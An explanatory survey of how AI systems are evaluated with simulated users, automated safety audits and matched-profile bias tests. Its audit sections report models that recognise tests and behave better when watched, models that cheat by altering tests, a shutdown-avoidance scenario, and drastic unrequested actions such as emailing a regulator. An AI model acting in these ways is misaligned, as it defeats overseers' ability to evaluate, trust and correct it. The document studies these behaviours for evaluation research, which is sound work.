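A simulated user that reacts the same way to good and bad assistants can't be a useful tester, however natural it sounds. Meshi and colleagues test for this with counterfactual validation, which checks how a simulator reacts to an assistant unlike any in its training data.

In one study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes, and about a fifth of their conversations were routed to a deliberately bad assistant. It was instructed to misread keywords subtly, ask tangential questions and insert "fun facts", and its product search was also worse. Participants reported frustration more than twice as often with it as with the good assistant.

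The researchers then built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant, let them talk to the bad one, and compared the results with those of people who had used it. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Compared with people using the bad assistant | Accepting recommendations | Number of messages |
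|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Simulator shown similar human conversations | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 0.02 | 0.44 |

For comparison, two random groups of people using the good assistant differed by 0.10 on accepting recommendations and 0.03 on the number of messages. The fine-tuned simulator therefore accepted the bad assistant's recommendations about as often as people did, but its conversations were still the wrong length. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a blog post about the study, describes the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant.

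This is more relevant to tester reliability than a human-likeness score, but it is still a fairly easy test. The study used only one kind of bad assistant, and agents competing for the same job usually differ less. A language model judged how frustrated the users were, but its ratings agreed only weakly with what participants said about themselves (τ of about 0.17), and human readers did no better. The comparison would therefore miss users who are annoyed but don't show it in the text.

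### Agreement with people's ratings

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested reliability more directly. 107 people had 909 conversations, each with one of nine assistants, to solve a maths problem or write a document, and rated the assistants. GPT-4o then played the same users, and a GPT-4o judge rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

The researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty or document type, then compared how people and simulated users ranked the groups. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. With a detailed user profile, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70. When the judge rated the human conversations instead, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. The judge may therefore account for much of the remaining error in maths.

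Details about how a person interacts, such as how often they ask for clarification, helped most in maths. Details about writing style alone made little difference in either task. This fits the findings on search, where a simulator could be easy to recognise and still rank systems well.

However, Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was about to repeat. If a student was short with a poor tutor, the profile may describe a curt and dissatisfied person, who then reacts badly to the same tutor. This would raise the correlation even if the simulated student couldn't tell a good tutor from a bad one. A developer with a new product also has no such conversations from which to extract profiles.

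### Planting faults to test the checks

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues at UCLA and Arena tested whether existing checks detect faults in a simulated user. They had GPT-5.6 Terra replay real users' sessions with agents, introduced one of ten faults at a time, and measured whether the simulator's scores dropped. They also proposed their own measures, which work at three levels.

| Level | What it compares | Planted faults |
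|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The order of the agents according to simulated users' reactions, and a reference order | Favouring one agent; staying dissatisfied because the original user was |
| Population | Patterns across all sessions, such as kinds of request, reactions to errors and how much information users provide | Approving broken work; stopping early; stating every requirement at the start |
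| Individual session | The goal, requirements and persona of one real user and their simulated copy | Changing the goal; dropping requirements; changing the writing style; switching language; debugging the agent's work |

Measures adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, those from VISTA detected five, and those from the User-Sim Index detected none. All four sets of measures missed favouritism towards one agent, even though this fault changed the agents' ranks.

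The new measures detected all ten faults, but Zhou and colleagues chose the faults and designed the measures to fill the gaps they had found. They also used a fairly lenient standard, counting a fault as detected if any one measure reliably fell. In a stricter test, they set a threshold that passed only 5% of sessions with individual-level faults. At that threshold, the best measure passed only 10% of the sound simulated sessions.

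The population measures could not detect populations in which the user approved broken work in half of the sessions. They also failed to detect users who stopped too early, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones and cutting their sessions short made them look more realistic.

Zhou and colleagues then applied the measures to six simulators. Each score is out of 100.

| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual session |
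|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method (GPT-5 mini) | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with a profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method (GPT-4.1) | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led on all three levels. SimulatorArena's method had a τ of 0.67 for nine agents, so it ordered about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, compared with 26 for Claude Sonnet 5. MIMESIS-9B, the model trained to behave like a user, came last on ranking. It saw only the agents' messages, which put it at a disadvantage in judging the files they produced.

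One pair of sessions shows how a ranking can go wrong. The user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user called both agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered both images and the other only wrote prompts for making them with another tool.

Even the ranking score relies on Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels of users' reactions, not on people's considered opinions. Because the model labelled both real and simulated users, its mistakes could make the two rankings agree more than they should. The formula also counts ending the session as a sign of satisfaction, although some users stop because they have given up.

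### An order for the checks

An evaluator should run the cheap checks before paying for a comparison with real people. These checks can rule out a simulator but can't show that it is reliable. If she already has human results for several agents, she should start with the comparison.

1. **Read individual sessions.** Check that the simulated user keeps to the goal and requirements, stays in the role of user and doesn't approve unfinished work. Fix these faults first, because they distort every later measurement.
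2. **Compare a good agent with a deliberately bad one.** If the simulated user is equally happy with both, it can't rank agents that are closer together. The evaluator should also tell it to favour one agent, to see whether her own measures would notice.
3. **Compare the population with real conversations from the same domain.** Two groups of real people provide the human ceiling. A classifier can help to find differences, provided that the evaluator runs the control tests and shows that it can detect small changes.
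4. **Have real people test several agents.** Compare the rankings and, if the success rate matters, the rates for easy and hard tasks separately. A simulator would put three agents in the right order by luck one time in six, but five agents only one time in 120. The agents should be about as close in quality as those the evaluator wants to compare later.
5. **Repeat the checks after a major change.** A new model behind the simulated user can change its behaviour, and a new kind of agent may do things that no earlier check covered.

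## What happens when safety audits rely on simulated users?

Safety audits with simulated users can uncover harmful behaviour before real users encounter it, and they let evaluators compare AI models in the same scenarios. They can't measure how often the behaviour will occur in real use, because the evaluators choose the scenarios. A model may also detect that a scenario is artificial and behave differently, so the results may not reflect how it behaves with real users.

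### How an automated audit works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, audits a target model using two other language models, an auditor and a judge. The researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of what to test, such as whether a coding assistant will tamper with a test it was told to leave alone. Based on this, the auditor writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents tools for the target and the results they return. If one approach isn't working, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. The judge then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception, flattery and encouraging a user's delusions.

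In a Petri audit, the auditor simulates the environment as well as the user. When an agent cancels an order on τ-bench, it changes a working database, but a Petri auditor has to make up the database's reply and keep it consistent with everything it made up earlier.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026), so that its results would be more credible as neutral evidence.

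### What the scores can support

Some audit findings don't depend on how common the simulated situation is in real life, and a single transcript can be enough to establish one. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seed instructions, for example, Anthropic saw several models try to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. By changing one feature of the scenario at a time, the researchers also found that models reported much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act.

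An audit's average score depends on its mix of scenarios, just as a shop agent's failure rate depends on the share of curt customers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls the frequency of scenarios that could provoke a given behaviour "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare scores with one another instead of treating them as absolute rates.

An audit that used a realistic mix of conversations would miss most rare behaviours. Petri 2.0 produces 362 transcripts per model. If these were ordinary conversations, a behaviour that occurs in one real conversation in 3,000 would appear in about 0.12 of them on average. The auditor therefore has to seek out situations that provoke the behaviour, which means the resulting rate can't be used to predict how often it occurs in real use.

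### When the target recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which some models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of conversations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit underestimates its misbehaviour. The audit can also rank two models in the wrong order.

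| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audits it recognises | 80% | 10% |
| Deceives when it recognises a test | 2% | 2% |
| Deceives when it doesn't | 10% | 6% |
| Deception rate in the audit | 3.6% | 5.6% |

Suppose Model A recognises the audit in 80% of conversations, and deceives the user in 2% of those and 10% of the rest. Its audit result is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. Model A looks safer than Model B, but it will deceive real users more often if neither model mistakes them for testers. So even comparing models requires some evidence that they recognise the audit about equally often, or that recognising it doesn't change their behaviour.

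In Anthropic's pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's, but it also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison.

Counting such remarks is the simplest way to measure evaluation awareness, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Making the scene more realistic

Some clues that a model is being tested come from the task, such as unusual authority and access to secret files. The researcher can't remove these without changing what the audit measures. Other clues come from the environment, such as implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obvious traps.

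Anthropic tried to remove the second kind in Petri 2.0. A realism classifier, itself a prompted language model, checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends back any it rates as implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions, for example adding specific names and places. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced spoken evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%.

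Misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. This wasn't necessarily an improvement, because in the rewritten scenarios the opportunity to misbehave came later in the conversation, hidden among mundane material, and some models missed it.

### The realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism with a judge model instead of relying on the target's remarks. The judge receives two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. An unbiased judge that couldn't tell the two apart would pick the audit about 50% of the time.

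The auditor built its scenarios from real system prompts (the standing instructions an assistant receives), tool definitions and code. In the audits, a simulated user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Across 50 audits, the real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated by altering the tests.

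This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of that behaviour. But most of the audits were still recognisable and, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that the user is real.

Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target learns that it will soon be shut down and could prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0% until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real materials then raised it to 19.3%. The judge also treated real conversations as suspicious when users had made harmful requests, so an audit about harm may lose to an ordinary conversation however well the auditor writes it. The win rate depends heavily on which real transcripts are used for comparison, and this evaluation used only 25 to 30.

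More convincing user messages didn't solve the problem either. In audits for flattery, a tool that imitated real users' messages raised the opening message's win rate from 23% to 47%, but barely changed the win rate for whole transcripts. The conversations still escalated too neatly, and their sensitive subjects still looked like test material.

The measure is flawed because the judges favoured whichever transcript came second, which Menon found by showing them the same pairs in both orders. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, an audit's win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when its transcript came second. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 7 to 9 points higher.

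Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit over the real conversation in 28% to 45% of pairs, even after averaging over both orders of presentation. Yet when it scored each transcript separately, every audit scored below every real conversation. The study used only ten of each, but it shows that a win rate of a third doesn't mean a third of audits would pass as real. Kissane and colleagues' finding that realism improved is more credible than their estimate of how much, because two other measures of realism also improved.

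### Realism can change which behaviour appears

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues tested a more compute-intensive method. At each step, the auditor drafts several versions of its next action, the target model criticises them, and the auditor revises them. The target model then picks the version that looks most like real use. The target model is also the judge in the table below, so a low win rate may partly reflect its skill at spotting tests.

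| Target | Win rate before | Win rate after | Score for concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Three of the models may have behaved better in the original audits because they recognised a test, but the method also made the scenarios longer, subtler and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but often went along when the harm was part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits never created the situation that had triggered them. The realistic conversations also strayed further from the seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. The change in score therefore reflects both greater realism and different requests, so an evaluator can't treat it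 as a correction for evaluation awareness.

Realism may not be the best use of computing when the goal is to find faults. A longer audit that used a similar amount of computing, with 235 turns instead of 30, let the auditor try many approaches. The worst behaviour it found was worse than anything the realistic audits typically produced. But even its most realistic attempts had a win rate of 18% with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for the new method on the same scenarios.

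### Simulated patients

Mental-health audits use simulated people because letting a chatbot mistreat a suicidal person would be unethical. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. Clinicians set the risk levels of its 100 personas at 30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. The developers then assigned other traits, such as age, social isolation and past suicidal thoughts, at random and independently of one another. GPT-5.2 added biographical details, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each suggested a phrase for the persona to use, and clinicians checked the result.

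The 100 personas cover many kinds of user, but they don't reproduce how common each kind is or how traits combine in real people. Isolation and past suicidal thoughts, for example, probably go together in real life, but among the personas they coincide only by chance. A chatbot's average score across the personas is therefore not an estimate of how it treats real people at risk.

A language model plays each persona in conversations of up to 30 turns. Early versions of the personas wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, like the overly polite customers on τ-bench. The developers now tell the model to match the persona's way of speaking and to leave if the conversation isn't helping. A judge model then answers up to 35 short questions about the chatbot's replies, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts.

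In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 conversations from an earlier version of the evaluation that used ten personas. The clinicians largely agreed about the chatbots' safety, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model agreed with their majority view at 0.81. These results support the scoring of the conversations but are not evidence that real patients would have had similar ones.

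The evidence on the simulated patients is weaker. Clinicians rated the realism of the patients' presentation of their problems at 3.43 out of 5 and of their communication at 2.89. The most common complaint was repetition. The larger test was worth running, because the developers had reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) that clinicians found a small early set "highly realistic".

Clinicians' ratings of a simulated user's suicide risk matched the persona 71.6% of the time, and most of the mismatched ratings were lower than the persona's risk level. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched only 36.5% of the time, while guessing among the three levels would match about a third. People who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so if simulated users don't hint when they should, the audit can't show how the chatbot handles people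 who do.

Belli and colleagues doubt the realism ratings. Clinicians mostly know how patients talk in therapy, but people tend to be much more direct with a chatbot, so it is unclear what the raters should have compared the conversations with. A low rating could mean the simulated user was unlike a patient but quite like a chatbot user, and a high one could mean the reverse.

The same doubt applies to the better realism ratings in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Petri to simulate users with five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, and six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. They ran three conversations for each of the 30 combinations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Across 488 ratings, 27 clinicians gave the exchanges an average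 of 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and the researchers found no case in which a chatbot recognised the audit. But the clinicians rated individual exchanges, where repetition is harder to notice than in the whole conversations that Bentley and colleagues used.

The auditor in these conversations tried to provoke a failure and could stop once it had one. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", which is reasonable for the kinds of failure that can occur but would be wrong for their frequency, since most real users aren't trying to make a chatbot fail. The scores also depend on which models act as auditor and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 1.02 to 1.9 when GPT-5 replaced the Claude models in both roles, though it was still below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the original audit.

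The version of VERA-MH that the clinicians rated has no personas under 18, although many teenagers ask chatbots for emotional support. An auditor can instead open an account as a teenager and type the messages herself. This tests the finished product, including any age checks and filters that a test through a programming interface would bypass. But the teenager is still invented, and an adult may be no better than a language model at imagining how a 13-year-old hints at self-harm.

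### Comparisons with real traffic

Real conversations contain things that test writers don't think of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares four standard safety tests with 20,000 conversations between real users and Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Ash and six general-purpose models got nearly perfect scores on two of the four tests. But one real user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it", and Ash's safety classifier didn't trigger when the user later mentioned only the symbols.

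Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, but Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them. In a separate random sample of 600 conversations, they found six that involved such a risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. From this, Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, estimated the failure rate at no more than 0.5%.

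That is a share of all conversations, almost all of which involved no risk. With only six relevant cases, Ash could fail about 39% of users at risk and still have a 5% chance of passing all six. A simulated audit can produce hundreds of high-risk conversations, so it is useful even to a company with many real conversations. The study also doesn't show how well the standard tests predict real failures, because it measured different things in the tests and in real use.

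Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these rates with the rates in real use after the new model's release. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

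For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had previously caused trouble, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for replay. The likely reason is that difficult prompts are a poor sample of what people ask. Artificial wording can't explain the failure, because those prompts also came from real users.

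Replay also brought evaluation awareness close to its level in real use. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. In the worst miss for GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better in the categories that changed.

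In a replay, the user can't respond to the new model's answer. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns, but they were counting misbehaviour in single replies. Testing for harm that builds up over a conversation, as in the audits by Weilnhammer and colleagues, still requires a real or simulated user who keeps responding.

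## Can fabricated matched profiles measure bias in an AI system?

Matched profiles can show that a name or another signal changes how an AI system treats otherwise identical people. To measure how much harm this does, the auditor also needs to know which cases the system handles in real use. Results depend heavily on the signal, the model and the setting, and recent audits disagree even about which groups AI systems favour.

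### From job adverts to language models

The method comes from experiments on employers. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. Some had names common among White Americans, such as Emily or Greg, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. The CVs with White names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the gap was about 2 points.

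In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real job adverts. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Each model acted as an HR manager and answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

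Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which calculates (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) from the two counts b and c. The result is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

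None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how developers train models reversed the gap. That's plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and didn't test the effect of training.

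A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out and left a gap of 3 points. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) argues that such changes are harmful whichever group they favour, because an applicant can lose a job over a name.

### Detecting a difference and estimating harm

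An auditor can detect a difference in how a model treats names without a representative set of CVs. If the model accepts a CV with the name Emily and rejects the same CV with the name Lakisha, and keeps doing so when the auditor repeats the test, the name has affected the decision, even if the CV is unusual.

Fabricated profiles alone aren't enough to estimate harm, because they can't supply the mix of real applications. The average effect on real applicants depends on that mix, just as an agent's failure rate depends on its mix of customers.

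*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT by OpenAI researchers, examined fairness to the person using a chatbot rather than to someone the chatbot is used to evaluate. The researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new replies, changing only the user's stored name. They then used GPT-4o to assess whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

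Chatbots give varied replies even to the same user, so some pairs of replies look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a chatbot suggests an engineering project half the time and a teaching project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the man gets engineering and the woman gets teaching, and in another quarter it's the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

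The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models in a random sample of English conversations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was above 2% when users asked for a story, so an audit that tested only story writing would have made the model look more than 20 times as biased as it was across ordinary requests. The rate in actual use would have been even lower than in the sample, because ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of conversations.

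These figures are better evidence about gender than about race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only at 0.67 for stereotypes about Black users and 0.34 for those about Hispanic users. The method also uses the same message under every name, so it misses any bias that arises because different groups write differently or ask about different things.

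The distinction between treatment and overall outcomes also matters in hiring. US regulators look at the adverse impact ratio, which is the share of one group's applicants who are selected divided by the share of another group's. They treat a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign. A low ratio may reflect bias or differences between the applicants.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, created matched profiles from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including interview transcripts. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Eight language models available in early 2024 generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. Since the versions of each application had the same qualifications,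 differences between applicants can't explain the gaps in ratings.

### What else a name signals

A name can suggest age, religion and other traits besides race or gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, warns that the racial signal in a name overlaps with social class. It doesn't treat its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because these names also suggest immigration status. If a model rejects an applicant named Lakisha because it associates her name with poverty, she still loses the interview, but the auditor would be wrong to attribute the whole effect to race.

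Auditors can also change too much at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to estimate a salary. The estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But the male and female versions differed in wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman, as well as in name, title and pronouns.

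In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers varied the wording separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. The combined gap would still be relevant if real men and women described themselves this way, but a language model wrote the lists of descriptions, and no human raters checked them.

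Different signals of the same identity can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. They signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or African American English, and measured how each signal changed the answers.

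Names from different lists had almost identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99, but the effects of African American English had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other signals for Black users. Labels and dialect often produced an average difference between Black and White users, while names usually produced little or none. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others White users. An audit that used only names could therefore miss bias in a model that treats people differently because of how they write.

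Dialect isn't a pure signal of race either, since it changes the wording of the whole request and not all Black Americans use it. But people who do use it will write to the chatbot that way, so the difference in its responses matters to them whatever the cause.

### Clean profiles and realistic settings

Real CVs differ in style and content in ways that correlate with race, gender and class, and fabricated CVs may lack these differences. *Bias in the Tails* suggests that audits with synthetic CVs therefore probably understate real bias. That is a reasonable guess, but in real CVs these differences could also offset the effect of a name.

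After removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from real applications, Gaebler and colleagues found that software could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately. A hiring tool that deletes names before scoring would pass any test that changes only the name, but it could still penalise applicants for the remaining clues.

Some evidence suggests that synthetic text can measure bias accurately. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found high correlations between the biases it measured with synthetic and with real text. However, it studied bias towards entities such as politicians, companies and countries, which a model may already associate with particular views. The result may not apply to unknown job applicants.

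The prompt around a CV can affect measured bias as much as the CV itself. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models CVs with a simple screening instruction and a warning against discrimination. Four open-weight models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and White candidates. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates.

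GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given Meta's details and limited to yes or no answers. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Gaps that appeared with realistic context always favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers removed the language about diversity from Meta's description.

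The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or gender changed, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning. An employer therefore can't rely on the explanations instead of running a matched test.

The wording of a job advert can change which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording can lead models to favour non-White candidates, while coded language about cultural fit can lead them to penalise the same candidates. So an auditor who tests one advert can't assume that the result holds for an employer's other vacancies.

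### Audits of current models

Two recent audits found no clear bias in any direction. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the overall shortlisting rate was 56%, and the rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points.

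When the four candidates had identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. But they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers asked what a request was for, the models described 89% of these identical sets as a test of fairness or bias. They may have ranked the candidates equal because they recognised the test, or because the instructions allowed equal ranks.

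Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by attaching the names to applications of different quality and rotating the names, so that each group had strong and weak applications equally often. The models described only 2% of these sets as bias tests and still showed no significant difference between groups.

This doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who tested older models with company details and strict selection. Vohra and Ravikiran included neither in their prompts and used only 12 basic profiles in each field. Current models could still show a gap inside an employer's actual hiring system.

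Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had 17 models in 24 configurations assess patients whose race and sex they either stated or signalled only through a name. None of their 1,386 comparisons across the models was significant after correction. They could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but their first, smaller study couldn't rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

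The choice of model made a much larger difference. The White male patient used for comparison received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital could choose a model that passes a bias test but recommends poor pain treatment for all patients.

### When the condition changes the person

Evaluators also run experiments on simulated people, for example to find out which of two chatbots users prefer. Although each persona talks to both chatbots, the comparison may be less well controlled than one between matched CVs. A persona leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model simulating that person may fill in different details for each chatbot. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem, known as user drift, as a form of selection bias.

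Suppose a persona specifies only "a 30-year-old man", and one health-coaching chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms while another discusses it in general terms. In the text that language models learn from, people who have technical conversations about exercise are more often serious athletes. The model playing the persona may therefore portray an athlete with the technical chatbot and a less active man with the general one. The figures below are invented.

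| | Technical chatbot | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes' satisfaction, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Other users' satisfaction, out of 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Average if half the users are athletes | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Share of athletes after drift | 80% | 20% |
| Average after drift | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Both kinds of user prefer the general chatbot by one point, but after drift the technical one scores 0.8 points higher overall, because athletes are easier to please and most of them ended up with the technical chatbot. Random assignment prevents this in an experiment on real people, because the chatbot they are assigned doesn't change whether they are athletes.

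Lin and colleagues show that the observed effect is the true effect plus the average selection bias. The bias is how much the average changes when the mix of users changes but the chatbot stays the same. Going from 20% to 80% athletes raises the average from 4.6 to 6.4 with the technical chatbot and from 5.6 to 7.4 with the general one, so the bias is 1.8 points in both cases. Subtracting 1.8 from the observed 0.8 gives a true effect of −1.

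In practice, an evaluator can't see which details the model has filled in. Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated user about a negative control outcome, something the condition couldn't have changed in a real person, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated population has changed. In the example, asking the men whether they were already serious athletes would give a total variation distance of 0.60.

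The distance won't be exactly zero even without drift. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and about 0.25 with five. Lin and colleagues used 30 answers per condition for most models but only five for Gemini 3 Flash, so its results are much less certain.

They tested six models in three experiments. In one, simulated Americans read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In the other two, a chatbot recommended a book or film with a positive or negative bias, and the user said how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B showed very little drift in the film experiment, perhaps because weaker models infer less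 about the user from the conversation.

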